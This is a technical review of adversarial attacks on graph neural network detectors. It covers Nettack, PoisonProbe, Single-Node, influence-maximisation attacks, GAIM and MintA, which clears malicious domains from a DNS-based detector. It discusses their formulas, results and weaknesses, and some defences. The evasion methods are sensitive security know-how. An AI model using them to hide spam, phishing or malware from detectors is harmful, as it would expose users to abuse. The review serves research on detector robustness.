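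The features in Cora are words from the abstracts of machine-learning papers. With the test in place, the words that Nettack changed most often for papers on neural networks included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference". Without it, they included "efforts" and "david", which had not appeared in any neural-network abstract. The attack still succeeded with the test in place. A similar test on edges rejects any change that visibly alters the network's degree distribution.

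However, the word test treats a text as a set of words, so it does not check whether the new word could fit into a readable sentence.

### Direct and influencer attacks compared

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora, the paper network Citeseer, and the network of political blogs from the 2004 US election. They used five random splits of each network, with known labels for 20% of the nodes. In each split they chose 40 targets that the surrogate had classified correctly: the 10 with the widest margin, the 10 with the narrowest and 20 at random. For influencer attacks, they picked five of the target's neighbours at random as the attacker's nodes. The budget was two changes more than the target's number of neighbours. After each attack they trained a GCN on the altered network and checked whether it still classified the target correctly. They repeated this training ten times per target,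 according to their 2019 summary.

| Share of targets classified correctly by a GCN | Cora | Citeseer | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Direct attack | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Random edges added to the target | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Influencer attack | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The direct attack misled the GCN about almost every target, even though the GCN had been retrained and differed from the surrogate. The influencer attack, in which the attacker does not control the target, had a much weaker effect, lowering accuracy by 23 percentage points on Cora, 26 on Citeseer and 7 on the blogs. Even random edges between the target and nodes of other classes did more damage than this planned attack through the target's neighbours.

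The influencer figures are approximate. The 2019 summary gives 0.64 for Cora instead of 0.67, and Ngo and colleagues point out that the original paper reported no standard deviations and that its data splits are not public. A quarter of the targets were the nodes closest to misclassification. Ngo and colleagues add that this selection leaves out many well-connected nodes, which are harder to attack, and so overstates success.

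The budget also made having many neighbours look less protective than it is. After direct attacks, the GCN correctly classified only 5% of targets with more than 100 edges, compared with 0.3% of those with five or fewer. But the attacker could make more than 100 changes for each target in the first group and at most seven for each in the second.

### How much of the effect came from content

The influencer attack could change edges as well as words, and edges had more effect, so these results do not show what an attacker could achieve by editing only the neighbours' text. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) report that attacks generally tend to add edges rather than modify features.

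Two of the results involved no word edits. The dataset list in Zügner and colleagues' conference slides shows that the blog network had no content features, so the fall from 0.93 to 0.86 came entirely from edge changes. The other result is for DeepWalk, which represents nodes using only their links. The influencer attack lowered its accuracy on Cora from 0.84 to 0.65, according to the 2019 summary. Edge changes alone can therefore produce a fall almost as large as the GCN's, though these results don't show how the attack on the GCN divided its budget between edges and words.

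Later results are harder to compare because implementations of Nettack differ. In GreatX, an open-source library, Nettack changes only edges unless the user turns on word changes. GreatX's influencer attack chooses the neighbours that most support the target's correct label instead of picking them at random. It also does not change the target's own edges, although the original paper's definition would allow an influencer to cut its edge to the target.

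None of the three networks contained spam or fraud. A topic label on a paper also differs from a spam label, because authors do not usually write abstracts to hide their subject.

### What the attacker has to know

In the main tests, the attacker knew the whole network and the training labels but had no access to the detector. Zügner and colleagues then limited the attacker's knowledge to a part of Cora around the target, starting with the nearest nodes. They trained the surrogate on that part alone and applied the resulting changes to the full network. A direct attack still did considerable damage when the attacker knew only 10% of the network. The influencer attack required more changes and knowledge of about 75% of the network.

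A likely reason is that a direct attack can succeed even with the imperfect choices that result when a surrogate trained on fewer than 300 papers estimates the word weights poorly. An influencer attack has much less margin for error.

Most spammers can't realistically know three quarters of a large social network. But Cora has fewer than 3,000 nodes, and it is unclear whether an attacker would need to know more nodes in a larger network or whether a few thousand around the target would be enough.

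### Later tests

Nettack remains a strong attack where linked nodes tend to share a label. When Ngo and colleagues allowed two to five changes on three such networks, it had the highest success rate of seven attacks in 36 of 48 comparisons. It did badly on two networks of Wikipedia pages where linked pages often have different labels. On those networks, a single change by Nettack made an undefended GCN misclassify only 2% to 3% of targets, compared with 62% for a simple gradient attack.

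Nettack is also hard to run on large networks. On a network of 169,000 papers, Ngo and colleagues could complete only three attacks within their 120-hour limit, and Nettack was not one of them. Jin and colleagues describe a faster variant, Fasttack, based on regularities in the changes that Nettack makes. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), an extended version of the original paper, presents such regularities as a first step towards detecting these attacks.

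*Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) provides better evidence on content edits. The attacker could not change any links and could falsify readings only from a few sensors other than the target. The detectors under attack predict each sensor's next reading from recent readings of related sensors, and raise an alarm if the actual reading is far from the prediction. False readings from other sensors can move the target's predicted reading towards a faulty reading and hide it, or away from a normal reading and cause a false alarm.

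The attack finds the sensors that most influence the target's score, then calculates small changes to their readings. Across three datasets, it reduced the detectors' F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, by 36% to 50% on average. An attacker can therefore seriously weaken a detector without changing the target or any link. However, sensor readings are easier to manipulate than text, because an attacker can change a number by any amount but can only add or remove whole words.

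## Editing a single account or document

Nettack's results do not show how much an attacker can do by rewriting a single text. Two later attacks, PoisonProbe and Single-Node, change no links and edit one node other than the target. PoisonProbe looks for the smallest edit that gives the target a chosen label, with no limit on its size. Single-Node limits the size of the edit in advance and counts how many targets it can cause to be misclassified.

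### PoisonProbe: the smallest edit that works

In *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020), an extension of a 2019 conference paper, Takahashi asked whether editing one node could change the label of a node not linked to it. The attacker has full access to a trained GCN. Takahashi calls the edit poisoning, but the GCN never trains on it, so the attack is evasion in this report's terms.

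Let $v$ be the target, $u$ the edited node and $t$ the class that the attacker wants the target to get. PoisonProbe searches for new features $x'_u$ that minimise

$$\|x'_u-x_u\|_2+\lambda\,\max\Big(0,\;\max_{c\ne t}Z_{vc}-Z_{vt}\Big)$$

where $Z_{vc}$ is the GCN's score for class $c$ at the target, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The first term is the size of the edit. The second measures how far the wanted class is behind the leading one, and it falls to zero once the wanted class leads.

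The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the target's label stays the same, and if it is too large, the edit is bigger than necessary. PoisonProbe tries up to nine values, lowering $\lambda$ after a success and raising it after a failure, and keeps the smallest edit that changes the label. For each value, it takes up to 1,000 small steps along the gradient.

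The search keeps every feature between 0 and 1 but does not require whole numbers, which makes the edits look smaller than they are. Adding one whole word has a size of 1, and so does adding a tenth of each of 100 words, because $\sqrt{100\times0.1^2}=1$. If all these words favour the class the attacker wants equally, the second edit moves a linear detector's score ten times as far. On Cora, an edit smaller than 1 was enough for more than 90% of targets one hop away. A real author would have to round such an edit to whole words, and Takahashi did not test whether it would still work.

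### Success by distance

For each distance, Takahashi drew 200 random combinations of a target, a wanted class and an edited node.

| Distance and depth of the GCN | Success on Cora | Success on Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hop, two layers | 100% | 100% |
| 2 hops, two layers | 92% | 100% |
| 3 hops, two layers | 0% | 8% |
| 3 hops, three layers | 54% | 87% |
| 4 hops, two layers | 0% | 0% |
| 4 hops, three layers | 0% | 6% |
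| 4 hops, four layers | 17% | 64% |

In a social network, a node two hops away is a friend of a friend, whom the target's owner may never have heard of. When Takahashi restricted Nettack to one neighbour, it misled the GCN in 68% of cases on Cora and 55% on Citeseer. But Nettack changes one feature at a time, so part of PoisonProbe's advantage comes from being able to use fractional values.

Deeper networks could be attacked from further away, but these attacks were less reliable. This is expected, since each further hop divides the edit's influence among more nodes. The successful edits at three and four hops were also much larger than those at two.

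The Cora results match the rule that $k$ layers carry an edit at most $k$ hops. The 8% on Citeseer appears to break it, so it must have another cause, which Takahashi does not discuss. The two impossible results on Citeseer, 8% and 6%, are both exactly one hop beyond the network's reach, as would happen if the experiment had overstated some distances by one hop, for example by ignoring some links that the GCN used. Counting targets that already had the wanted class as successes would not explain this pattern, because such cases would also have turned up at four hops, where the success rate was zero.

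### Which node to edit

The 92% for two hops on Cora comes from edited nodes picked at random. Takahashi also proposed a score for picking a better one, which needs only the links. It follows the shortest paths from a candidate to the target and divides at every node along the way:

$$\phi^{(m)}(u)=\sum_{k}\frac{\phi^{(m-1)}(k)}{d_k},\qquad \phi^{(1)}=1$$

Here $m$ is the candidate's distance from the target, the sum covers the candidate's neighbours that are one hop closer to the target, and $d_k$ is the number of neighbours of node $k$. At two hops, the score is the sum of $1/d_k$ over the neighbours the candidate and target share.

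Suppose one candidate reaches the target through a single node with two neighbours, and another reaches it through two nodes, one with 5 neighbours and one with 10. The first candidate scores 1/2. The second has two routes but scores only 1/5 + 1/10, or 0.3. The first scores higher because a middle node with few neighbours mixes the edited text with little else before passing the result on.

The score closely resembles the exact weight of a two-hop node in the linear surrogate used by Zügner and colleagues, but it leaves out how many links the candidate has. In the exact formula, a candidate with one link has about seven times the weight of a candidate with 99 links that reaches the target through the same middle node. Takahashi reports that candidates with equal scores needed edits of similar size, so leaving out the number of links may seldom have mattered on these networks.

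To test the score, Takahashi attacked each of 200 targets from nodes two hops away with different scores. The highest-scoring node needed the smallest edit for 85% of targets on Cora and 90% on Citeseer. Using that node raised the success rate on Cora to 99%, with an average edit size of 4.8, compared with 44.7 for the lowest-scoring node.

These sizes cannot be the distances in the formula above. Cora has 1,433 features between 0 and 1, so no edit can be larger than $\sqrt{1433}$, or about 38. They may be squared distances, in which case 4.8 corresponds to adding or removing about five words, and 44.7 to about 45. An average text in Cora has about 19 of the listed words, so an attacker who chose a bad node would have to replace its text entirely.

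### Other nodes that change label

An edit affects every node within reach of the edited one, not only the target. On Cora, an attack from one hop away changed the labels of a median of 4 other nodes, and an attack from two hops away changed a median of 13.5. The means were higher, at 11.3 and 22.2, because a few attacks changed many labels. Only 2% of the one-hop attacks and none of the two-hop attacks left all other labels unchanged.

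Attacks from two hops away do more collateral damage because they need larger edits, and because the nodes in between receive more of the edit than the target does. In the earlier chain of three nodes, the node at the far end has a weight of 1/6 on the target and 5/18 on the middle node, so an edit that moves the target's score by 1 moves the middle node's score by about 1.7.

Collateral label changes can expose the attacker, for example if a dozen accounts change label just after one of them posts. Takahashi added a penalty to the objective for each bystander whose label changes. This lowered the average number of relabelled bystanders from 11.3 to 9.3 for one-hop attacks but barely changed it for two-hop attacks. Choosing a high-scoring node to edit helped more. A two-hop attack on Cora relabelled 12 other nodes on average when it edited the highest-scoring node, compared with 23 when it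 edited the lowest-scoring node.

### Single-Node: a limited number of words

*Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks* (Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues, 2020, revised 2022) describes a user who joins a social network and for a while makes ordinary connections and posts ordinary messages. The user then publishes one crafted post, which makes the detector block an innocent user or clear a malicious one. In the basic version of the attack, the attacker cannot choose which node to edit, and the researchers pick one at random from those within reach of the target.

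The attacker may change only a fixed share of the features. On Cora and Citeseer, where each feature records whether a word is present, the limit is 1% of the vocabulary. That allows 14 changed words on Cora, where the average text has about 19 words, and 37 on Citeseer, where the average is about 33. Finkelshtein and colleagues wanted the limit to stay below the average so that the edit would not stand out, but the attacker can still replace most of a text.

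The attack calculates how the target's error would respond to a tiny change in each feature of the edited node:

$$\eta\leftarrow\eta+\gamma\,\nabla_\eta J(v)$$

Here $\eta$ is the edit so far, $J(v)$ is the GCN's error on the target, and $\gamma$ is the step size. To produce a particular wrong label, the attack instead steps in the direction that lowers the error for that label. Word-frequency features can change by small amounts, and after each step the attack trims the edit back to the limits. When features are 0 or 1, the attack flips the single word with the largest gradient, recalculates the gradients, and repeats until the label changes or the edit reaches the limit. The attack needs gradients from the detector or a surrogate.

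Besides the two networks of computer science papers, Finkelshtein and colleagues used PubMed (a network of medical papers) and a Twitter network in which the detector has to identify hateful users. They attacked every node in the test set and measured the accuracy of a two-layer GCN.

| Edited node | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 68.5% | 78.5% | 89.1% |
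| Random node within reach | 71.5% | 47.7% | 74.3% | 85.5% |
| Random node that is not a neighbour | 76.5% | 61.2% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| Node with the largest gradient | 64.4% | 37.5% | 68.5% | 53.9% |
| Neighbour with the fewest links | 61.2% | 34.5% | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| The target itself | 53.4% | 23.4% | 46.3% | 80.1% |

Editing a randomly chosen node lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora by 9 percentage points, or about one in nine of the targets it had classified correctly. Two other kinds of GNN lost 8 and 10 points. In an eight-layer GCN, the attack was also weaker the further the edited node was from the target, and accuracy levelled off at four hops. Finkelshtein and colleagues suggest that most networks do not need so many layers, so the extra ones learn to pass on little of what they receive.

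The content of the edit also mattered. On PubMed, deleting everything in the edited node lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, compared with 4.2 points for the calculated edit. An attacker therefore gains little by emptying a neighbour and has to supply words that point to the wrong class. Editing more nodes steadily lowered accuracy, which fell to 59.7% on PubMed with five random nodes.

### The value of choosing the node

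On Cora, an attacker who edits the target's least-connected neighbour does about twice as much damage as one who edits a random node. This choice works because the GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few other links. It requires knowing only the links around the target, yet on every network except Twitter it did better than following the gradient. Finkelshtein and colleagues think that a single gradient step is a poor way to compare several harmful nodes.

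Evidence from sensor networks also suggests that the choice of node matters. Xaviar and Ardakanian's attack chooses five sensors and calculates false readings for them. They tested these two parts separately by putting each into a version of Nettack that changes only readings. Their choice of sensors weakened the detector more than their readings did in all six combinations of detector and dataset. On a water distribution network, for example, their choice of sensors lowered one detector's F1 score from 0.77 to 0.62, while their readings lowered it to 0.72.

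The Twitter results are the most relevant to abuse detection and also the strangest. Editing a random node made little difference, but editing one the attacker chose lowered accuracy by 35 points. This did far more damage than editing the target itself, which was the strongest attack elsewhere.

The GCN's weights may explain this. The average Twitter user in the data had about 46 links, compared with about 4 for a paper in Cora. Suppose a target has 45 neighbours, one with no other links and the rest with 45 links each. After two rounds, the target's own text has a weight of 0.032 in its score, while the text of the neighbour with one link has a weight of 0.054. If the target instead has 4 neighbours, one with no other links and the rest with 4 links each, the weights are 0.26 for its own text and 0.22 for that of the neighbour with one link. A well-connected account can therefore depend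 more on a single follower with no other links than on its own posts, at least in a GCN.

The test set had only 249 users, so the 3.6-point fall in accuracy with a random node amounts to about nine users. The results for chosen nodes varied widely between the five runs, with standard deviations of 9.8 and 11.2 points, so it is unclear which way of choosing was better. Accuracy also does not separate the hateful users the attack cleared from the ordinary users it got flagged.

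The edits allowed on Twitter were also large. Finkelshtein and colleagues let the attacker change 1,000 of 10,000 word frequencies by up to 0.01 each, while an average user had about 520 words with a mean frequency of 0.0009. These limits were well above the averages in the data, although their own rule was that an edit should stay below them. The total permitted change was about 20 times the sum of an average user's word frequencies. The attack usually changed fewer features than the limit allowed, but it is unclear how much of the 35-point fall would remain under a stricter limit.

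### Can one edit produce any label?

Finkelshtein and colleagues tested whether editing one node could give a target a specific wrong label. On Cora, editing a random node succeeded for 9.1% of targets, and editing the least-connected neighbour succeeded for 17.0%. The best result against a GCN was 30.9%, on Citeseer. These results do not support their claim that an attacker can force a GNN to give any target a chosen label by slightly changing one arbitrary node.

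PoisonProbe also aimed for a specific label and succeeded in 92% to 100% of cases within two hops. The two studies trained their GCNs on different amounts of labelled data, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the main difference is probably the edit, since PoisonProbe could change as many words as it needed, and by fractional amounts. A single node can push almost any nearby target to any label if its content is unrestricted, but usually not if it is limited to 14 whole words.

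Whether an attack forces a chosen label or any wrong label matters less for a spam detector, because there are only two labels and any error produces the other one. The relevant results are therefore those for any wrong label, although Cora has seven classes, so a target there can be misclassified in six ways.

### Misleading as many nodes as possible

The collateral changes that could expose PoisonProbe can also be an attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to discredit a detector, or clear a whole group of accounts, may want each edit to change as many labels as possible. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021) showed in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* that this resembles influence maximisation, a problem from the study of social networks in which an advertiser looks for a few people to persuade first so that a product or idea spreads as widely as possible.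 In one common model, each person adopts the idea once the combined influence of contacts who have adopted it passes that person's threshold.

Ma and colleagues considered an attacker who adds the same change $\epsilon$ to the features of every node in a small set $S$. They used a GCN with plain averages and assumed, as Xu, Li and colleagues had, that all paths through the network are equally likely to be active. The attack's expected effect on a node's scores is then a simple sum, and node $v$ gets a wrong label when

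$$\sum_{u\in S}B_{vu}>\theta_v,\qquad \theta_v=\frac{\text{lead of the correct class at }v}{(W_c-W_y)^{\top}\epsilon}$$

The influence $B_{vu}$ is the probability that a random walk from $v$, with one step per layer, ends at $u$. The denominator is how much the change favours the strongest wrong class $c$ over the correct class $y$, before the network dilutes it. The threshold $\theta_v$ rises with the GCN's confidence in its classification of $v$ and falls as the change gets stronger.

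Suppose the correct class leads by 0.6 at some node, and the change adds 3 in favour of a wrong class, so the threshold is 0.6/3 = 0.2. Editing one node with an influence of 1/6 is not enough to change the label, and neither is editing another with an influence of 1/12. Editing both gives a combined influence of 0.25, which changes the label.

A person who adopts an idea goes on to influence others, but a node's wrong label in a GCN does not affect its neighbours' labels, because the GCN does not pass labels between nodes.

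Finding the best set of nodes is computationally hard even when the thresholds are known, and an attacker without access to the detector does not know them. Ma and colleagues treated the thresholds as random. They proved that if low positive thresholds are at least as likely as high ones, the expected number of errors shows diminishing returns, meaning that a node adds less the more nodes the attacker has already chosen. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the node with the largest gain, then works well. If the thresholds are spread evenly up to some value $a$, it maximises

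$$\sum_v\min\Big(\sum_{u\in S}B_{vu},\;a\Big)$$

The cap $a$ stops the attacker from wasting edits on nodes that probably have a wrong label already, so the chosen nodes are far apart. On a small artificial network with four communities, the method chose nodes in all four.

### Limits on the nodes and the results

An attacker with one target does best by editing a neighbour with few links, but one who wants many errors does better by editing nodes with many links. These often belong to celebrities or large organisations and are hard to take over. Ma and colleagues therefore barred the attacker from editing the 10% of nodes with the most links, or the top 30% in a stricter test, and allowed edits to 1% of all nodes.

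With the 10% rule, the GCN's accuracy on Cora fell from 85.5% to 68.8%, compared with 77.6% when the edited nodes were chosen at random. For every node edited, about 17 lost their correct label. On PubMed, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 67.5%, compared with 79.1% for random nodes. The 10% rule beat the best earlier rule of thumb by much less, 1.2 points on Cora and 2.9 on PubMed.

Ma and colleagues trained 20 GCNs of their own and used them to pick the 2% of features with the most effect. They then added 10 to each of these features or subtracted 10 from it. No text can produce such values on Cora, where a word is either present or absent. They held the edit constant because they were studying which nodes to choose and wanted to compare the choices fairly, but the falls in accuracy are weak evidence of what an author could achieve.

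Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GAIM*, chose the nodes and the edits together and kept every feature within its normal range. They trained a linear surrogate like Nettack's. For each candidate node $u$, they worked out which nearby nodes an edit could push into each wrong class $c$, and called this set $M_{uc}$. The candidate's score is the size of the largest such set:

$$S_u=\max_c|M_{uc}|$$

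The best edit for a neighbour changes the features that contribute most to the surrogate's score, up to the limit. The attack combines the changes that recur most often across neighbours into one edit. These changes must all push towards the same wrong class, because changes that favour different wrong classes would partly cancel out. The attack counts each neighbour for only one edited node.

GAIM lowered a GCN's accuracy from 86.3% to 67.6% on Cora and from 85.0% to 61.1% on PubMed by editing 1% of nodes and changing 2% of their features, with the best-connected 10% of nodes off limits. Ma and colleagues obtained smaller falls with impossible feature values. On Cora, the 2% limit allows changes to 28 words, which is more than an average text contains. When Yang and colleagues used the same edit for every node instead of tailoring it, accuracy on Cora fell only to 77.7%, so here the content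 of the edit contributed about as much as the choice of nodes.

Yang and colleagues also reran the method of Ma and colleagues. On Cora, it did no better against a GCN than choosing nodes at random. It left the GCN's accuracy at about 83.5%, compared with 82.6% for random choice. This may be because of the strength of the edits. Ma and colleagues had noted that weaker edits call for a higher cap $a$, and that with very weak edits a simpler rule without a cap sometimes did better than their method. The simpler rule also did better in the rerun, leaving accuracy at 80.7%. How well a method for choosing nodes works can therefore depend heavily on how much the attacker can change at each node.

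The results varied on larger networks. When Yang and colleagues edited 0.1% of the nodes in a network of 233,000 Reddit posts, a GCN's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 73.1%. On Flickr, an image network, it fell from 51.9% to 44.5%, but editing randomly chosen nodes also lowered it to 48.0%. The Reddit features are numbers that a language model or similar tool computes from text. Yang and colleagues attribute the large fall on Reddit to the attack's freedom to set these numbers to the highest or lowest value found anywhere in the data.

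GAIM can also target a single label, which is closer to what a spammer needs. The attacker then counts only neighbours that currently have that label, such as accounts flagged as spam, and looks for edits that change their label. For the three most vulnerable labels in each network, this lowered accuracy by an average of 69% on Cora and 42% on PubMed.

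## Malicious domains that alter one another's scores

Criminals who spread malware or run phishing sites often own many domains, and they want a detector to label all of them benign. *Multi-Instance Adversarial Attack on GNN-Based Malicious Domain Detection* (Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues, 2023) cites a phishing study in which three attackers owned 19, 106 and 309 domains. In Takahashi's experiments, the other nodes that changed label did not belong to the attacker. Here they can, so an edit that gets one domain labelled benign may cause the detector to flag another of the attacker's domains. Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues designed an attack called MintA to deal with this interference.

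### From lookup logs to a graph

Before a computer opens a website, it asks the domain name system (DNS) for the site's IP address, the number that identifies its server. Network operators and security companies log these lookups, and a detector can turn the logs into a graph of domains, IP addresses and client computers. The graph in MintA's tests has four kinds of edge:

- A client has an edge to each domain it looked up.
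- A domain has an edge to each IP address that the DNS returned for it.
- Two domains have an edge if they fall under the same registered name, as mail.example.com and shop.example.com do.
- Two domains have an edge if their names share enough letter sequences.

Each domain also has 21 features that describe its name, such as its length and whether it contains digits. *Practical Attacks Against DNS Reputation Systems* (Galloway, Karakolios and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler design in which the graph contains only domains, and the weight of an edge grows with the number of IP addresses that the two domains have shared.

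The detector starts from domains already known to be good or bad. *MANTIS* (Deniz, Nabeel and colleagues, 2025) labels a domain as malicious if at least five scanners flag it on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from more than 90 scanners. A GNN trained on such labels then scores the remaining domains from their features and neighbours.

A domain's neighbours help show whether it is malicious because attackers reuse servers. Deniz and colleagues found that more than 80% of the IP addresses hosting malicious domains on a given day had also been in use in the previous week. In a sample of all domains, 0.2% were malicious, compared with 6.3% of those around addresses that had hosted malicious domains. Since most domains were benign even in the second group, a shared address alone is weak evidence. Shared addresses are also misleading for hacked sites, which made up about 18% of the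 malicious domains on daily blocklists and usually share servers with legitimate sites.

A detector can therefore rate the same domain differently depending on the domains around it. *DNS-GT* (2026) presents a detector that processes sequences of lookups, and gives the example of a Mozilla address that supplies Firefox updates. The detector rates the address as benign on its own or among benign lookups, but as malicious among lookups of advertising and tracking domains.

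### What the attacker knows and can change

MintA is a black-box evasion attack in which the attacker also knows nothing about other people's domains. Nazzal and colleagues queried the detector for 600 verdicts on domains from a separate dataset, then used those verdicts to train a linear surrogate model like Nettack's.

The attacker also has to guess which features and links the detector uses, and assumes the common ones. In the experiments, the detector used every feature that the attacker edited, so the results do not measure how much a wrong guess would weaken the attack.

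Nazzal and colleagues treat five of the 21 features as editable: the length of the name, a "www" prefix, a single-character part, a repeated prefix and the presence of digits. Others are much harder to change. For example, only accredited institutions can register a name ending in ".edu".

The attacker can also change three of the four kinds of link, all except the links to clients. Moving a domain to another server changes its IP link, and choosing a different name can create or remove the two kinds of link between domains.

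MintA computes changes to features and links separately, but a domain's name determines both. Its feature attack holds the links fixed, although a new name can add or remove a similarity link. An existing domain cannot be renamed, so an attacker who wants to change the registered part of the name must register a new domain and move the campaign to it.

### Why separate edits do not add up

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from an experiment. Domains A and B have the same owner and a link between them. The detector flags any score above zero, and both domains score 1.0. It gives different weights to a domain's own features and to its neighbour's. The owner can make one of two changes to each name:

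- Change P lowers the domain's own score by 2.0 but raises its sibling's by 1.5.
- Change Q lowers the domain's own score by 0.8 and its sibling's by 0.5.

| Changes made | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| P to A only | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| P to both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q to A only | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Q to both | −0.3 | −0.3 |

An attack that selects changes for one domain at a time chooses change P for each, because P lowers that domain's own score more than change Q does. P would clear either domain if it were the owner's only change, but neither is cleared when the owner applies P to both. The owner can clear both domains by applying Q to each, even though applying Q to only one would not clear it.

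Nazzal and colleagues give a formal argument for interference, based on the surrogate. As in Nettack, $B=\hat A^2$ holds the weights of nodes on one another and $W$ the feature weights. For a change $\Delta X_i$ to the features of domain $i$, they measure the effects on domain $i$ and on a linked sibling $j$ by

$$F_i=\|B\,\Delta X_i\,W\|^2,\qquad F_j=\|B\,(\Delta X_i+H_j)\,W\|^2$$

where $H_j$ is the message that $j$ already receives from its neighbours. The change that maximises $F_i$ depends only on $W$, while the one that maximises $F_j$ also depends on $H_j$. Since siblings receive different messages, the best change for one domain is generally not the best for another.

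That is weaker than showing that the change harms the sibling. In this surrogate, a feature change that helps one domain cannot harm another. As with Nettack's word changes, the effect on the lead of "benign" over "malicious" differs between domains only by the factor $B_{ji}$. This factor is never negative, so the lead moves in the same direction at every domain the change reaches. The squared measures do not show this because they record how far the scores move but not the direction. Harm from feature changes must therefore come from something the surrogate leaves out, such as different weights for different kinds of link, as in the illustration. Changes to links can do harm even in the surrogate, for example by giving a sibling a new malicious neighbour.

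The experimental evidence for interference is stronger. Nazzal and colleagues took 100 domains belonging to one simulated attacker and attacked them one after another with IG-ADV, an earlier method that plans each edit for a single node. When IG-ADV attacked only one domain, it got the detector to label that domain benign more than 80% of the time. Its success rate fell considerably as it attacked more domains, although the limits on each edit stayed the same.

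### Planning for the siblings too

MintA still works through the domains in turn, but for each one it looks for the change that solves

$$\max_{\Delta X_i}\;\alpha\,\Delta L_i+\beta\sum_{j\in N(i)}\frac{1}{d_j}\,\Delta L_j$$

Here $\Delta L_i$ is the rise in the surrogate's error on domain $i$, $N(i)$ is the set of siblings linked to it, and $d_j$ is the number of links that sibling $j$ has. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the domain itself and its siblings count. In the illustration, each domain has one link. With both constants set to 1 and falls in score used in place of rises in error, change P has a value of 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 and change Q has a value of 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, so the attack would choose Q.

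Nazzal and colleagues solve this approximately. They use a standard matrix calculation to find the best change for the domain and for each sibling separately, and take a weighted average of these changes. They set the five editable features to the values closest to the result. To change links, MintA repeatedly picks the pair of nodes for which adding or removing a link gives the highest average of the two measures.

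The objective considers only siblings one hop away, and ignores other people's domains because the attacker cannot see them.

### How many domains MintA cleared

The attack targeted DeepDom, a 2020 GNN that handles several kinds of node and link. DeepDom's original data are private, so Nazzal and colleagues combined lookup logs from a Norwegian broadband company with *PDNS-Net* (2022), a public graph expanded from known malicious domains. The combined data cover about 478,000 domains, only 7% of them labelled. The main tests used a graph of 4,000 nodes, 100 of which belonged to the attacker.

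No data on a real attacker's domains were available, so the tests used two substitutes. In one, the researchers registered 100 new domains, and the detector flagged an average of 29.6 of them before the attack. In the other, they picked 100 linked domains already labelled malicious, and the detector flagged 93.3. The table gives averages over 30 trials, and the "flagged after" columns are calculated from the other figures.

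| What MintA changed | New: cleared | New: exposed | New: flagged after | Known: cleared | Known: exposed | Known: flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name features | 23.7 | 9.2 | 15.1 | 71.8 | 1.3 | 22.8 |
| Links through a registered name | 21.9 | 8.5 | 16.2 | 62.5 | 0.3 | 31.1 |
| Links to IP addresses | 15.6 | 10.6 | 24.6 | 55.9 | 0.6 | 38.0 |
| Links through similar names | 20.1 | 7.0 | 16.5 | 57.8 | 0.9 | 36.4 |
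| Features and registered-name links | 23.7 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 76.5 | 0.5 | 17.3 |

The headline success rate of over 80% is the share of previously flagged domains that the attack cleared. It was 82% for the known malicious domains when MintA changed both features and registered-name links, and highest, at 92%, for new domains when it changed features and similar-name links. These rates don't count the siblings that the attack exposed. When MintA changed the IP links of new domains, it exposed about two domains for every three it cleared, so it reduced the number flagged only from 29.6 to 24.6. Nazzal and colleagues attribute this weak result to the attacker's small number of IP addresses.

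The known malicious domains provide a better test than the new ones, which hosted no real attacks. The detector had missed 70% of the new domains before MintA changed anything. The reviewers, whose concerns appear with the paper, objected that the attacker had already largely succeeded in that setting.

MintA also changed the labels of directly neighbouring domains that the attacker did not own. The detector stopped flagging about 29 of them and began flagging about 7 benign ones, a tenth of the benign neighbours. Nazzal and colleagues nevertheless consider these effects too small to raise suspicion.

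The MintA paper compares its attack with two that target one node at a time, IG-ADV for features and PGD-ADV for links. MintA got more of the attacker's domains classified as benign and caused fewer to be flagged as malicious. The paper's reviewers questioned whether IG-ADV was a suitable baseline, since it was designed for edits that preserve the graph's structure and feature statistics, a constraint MintA does not have.

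### Cost and defences

The attack needed the 600 verdicts but little computing time. Planning the edits took 22 seconds for 100 domains and less than five minutes for 1,000. Nazzal and colleagues did not test how success depends on the number of verdicts. Full access to the detector's weights improved the results, but the attack still failed on some domains because the linear surrogate does not fully match the detector. More complex surrogates did worse.

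The budget for feature changes was 5.38 per domain, or $\sqrt{5^2+4}$, which is just enough to move the name length across its full range of 5 and flip all four yes-or-no features. The attacker could therefore set every editable feature of every domain freely, and the effective limit was which features were editable.

Two simple defences had little effect. The first flags domains with unusual features. When Nazzal and colleagues set it to flag 100 of the 4,000 nodes, it caught only 2 of the attacker's 100, about as many as random selection would. The second removes links between dissimilar nodes. It weakened the attack on links more than the attack on features, but did not stop either one.

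### Later tests and hardening

No one appears to have independently repeated the original experiments. The closest test is by Deniz and colleagues, including Khalil, one of MintA's designers. They ran MintA against their own detector, MANTIS, which had been in operation for more than a year. MANTIS's accuracy stayed above 90% when the attack altered 15% of the domains, and training it on attacked examples brought its accuracy almost back to normal.

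These results are encouraging but not decisive. Accuracy is measured over all domains, including those that were not attacked, so a fall of 7 percentage points would mean new errors on almost half of the 15% that were. The attack also changed only IP addresses, which had been the least effective option against DeepDom. MANTIS has some protection against changes to names because it also relies on hosting features that are hard to fake, such as a long record of frequent lookups.

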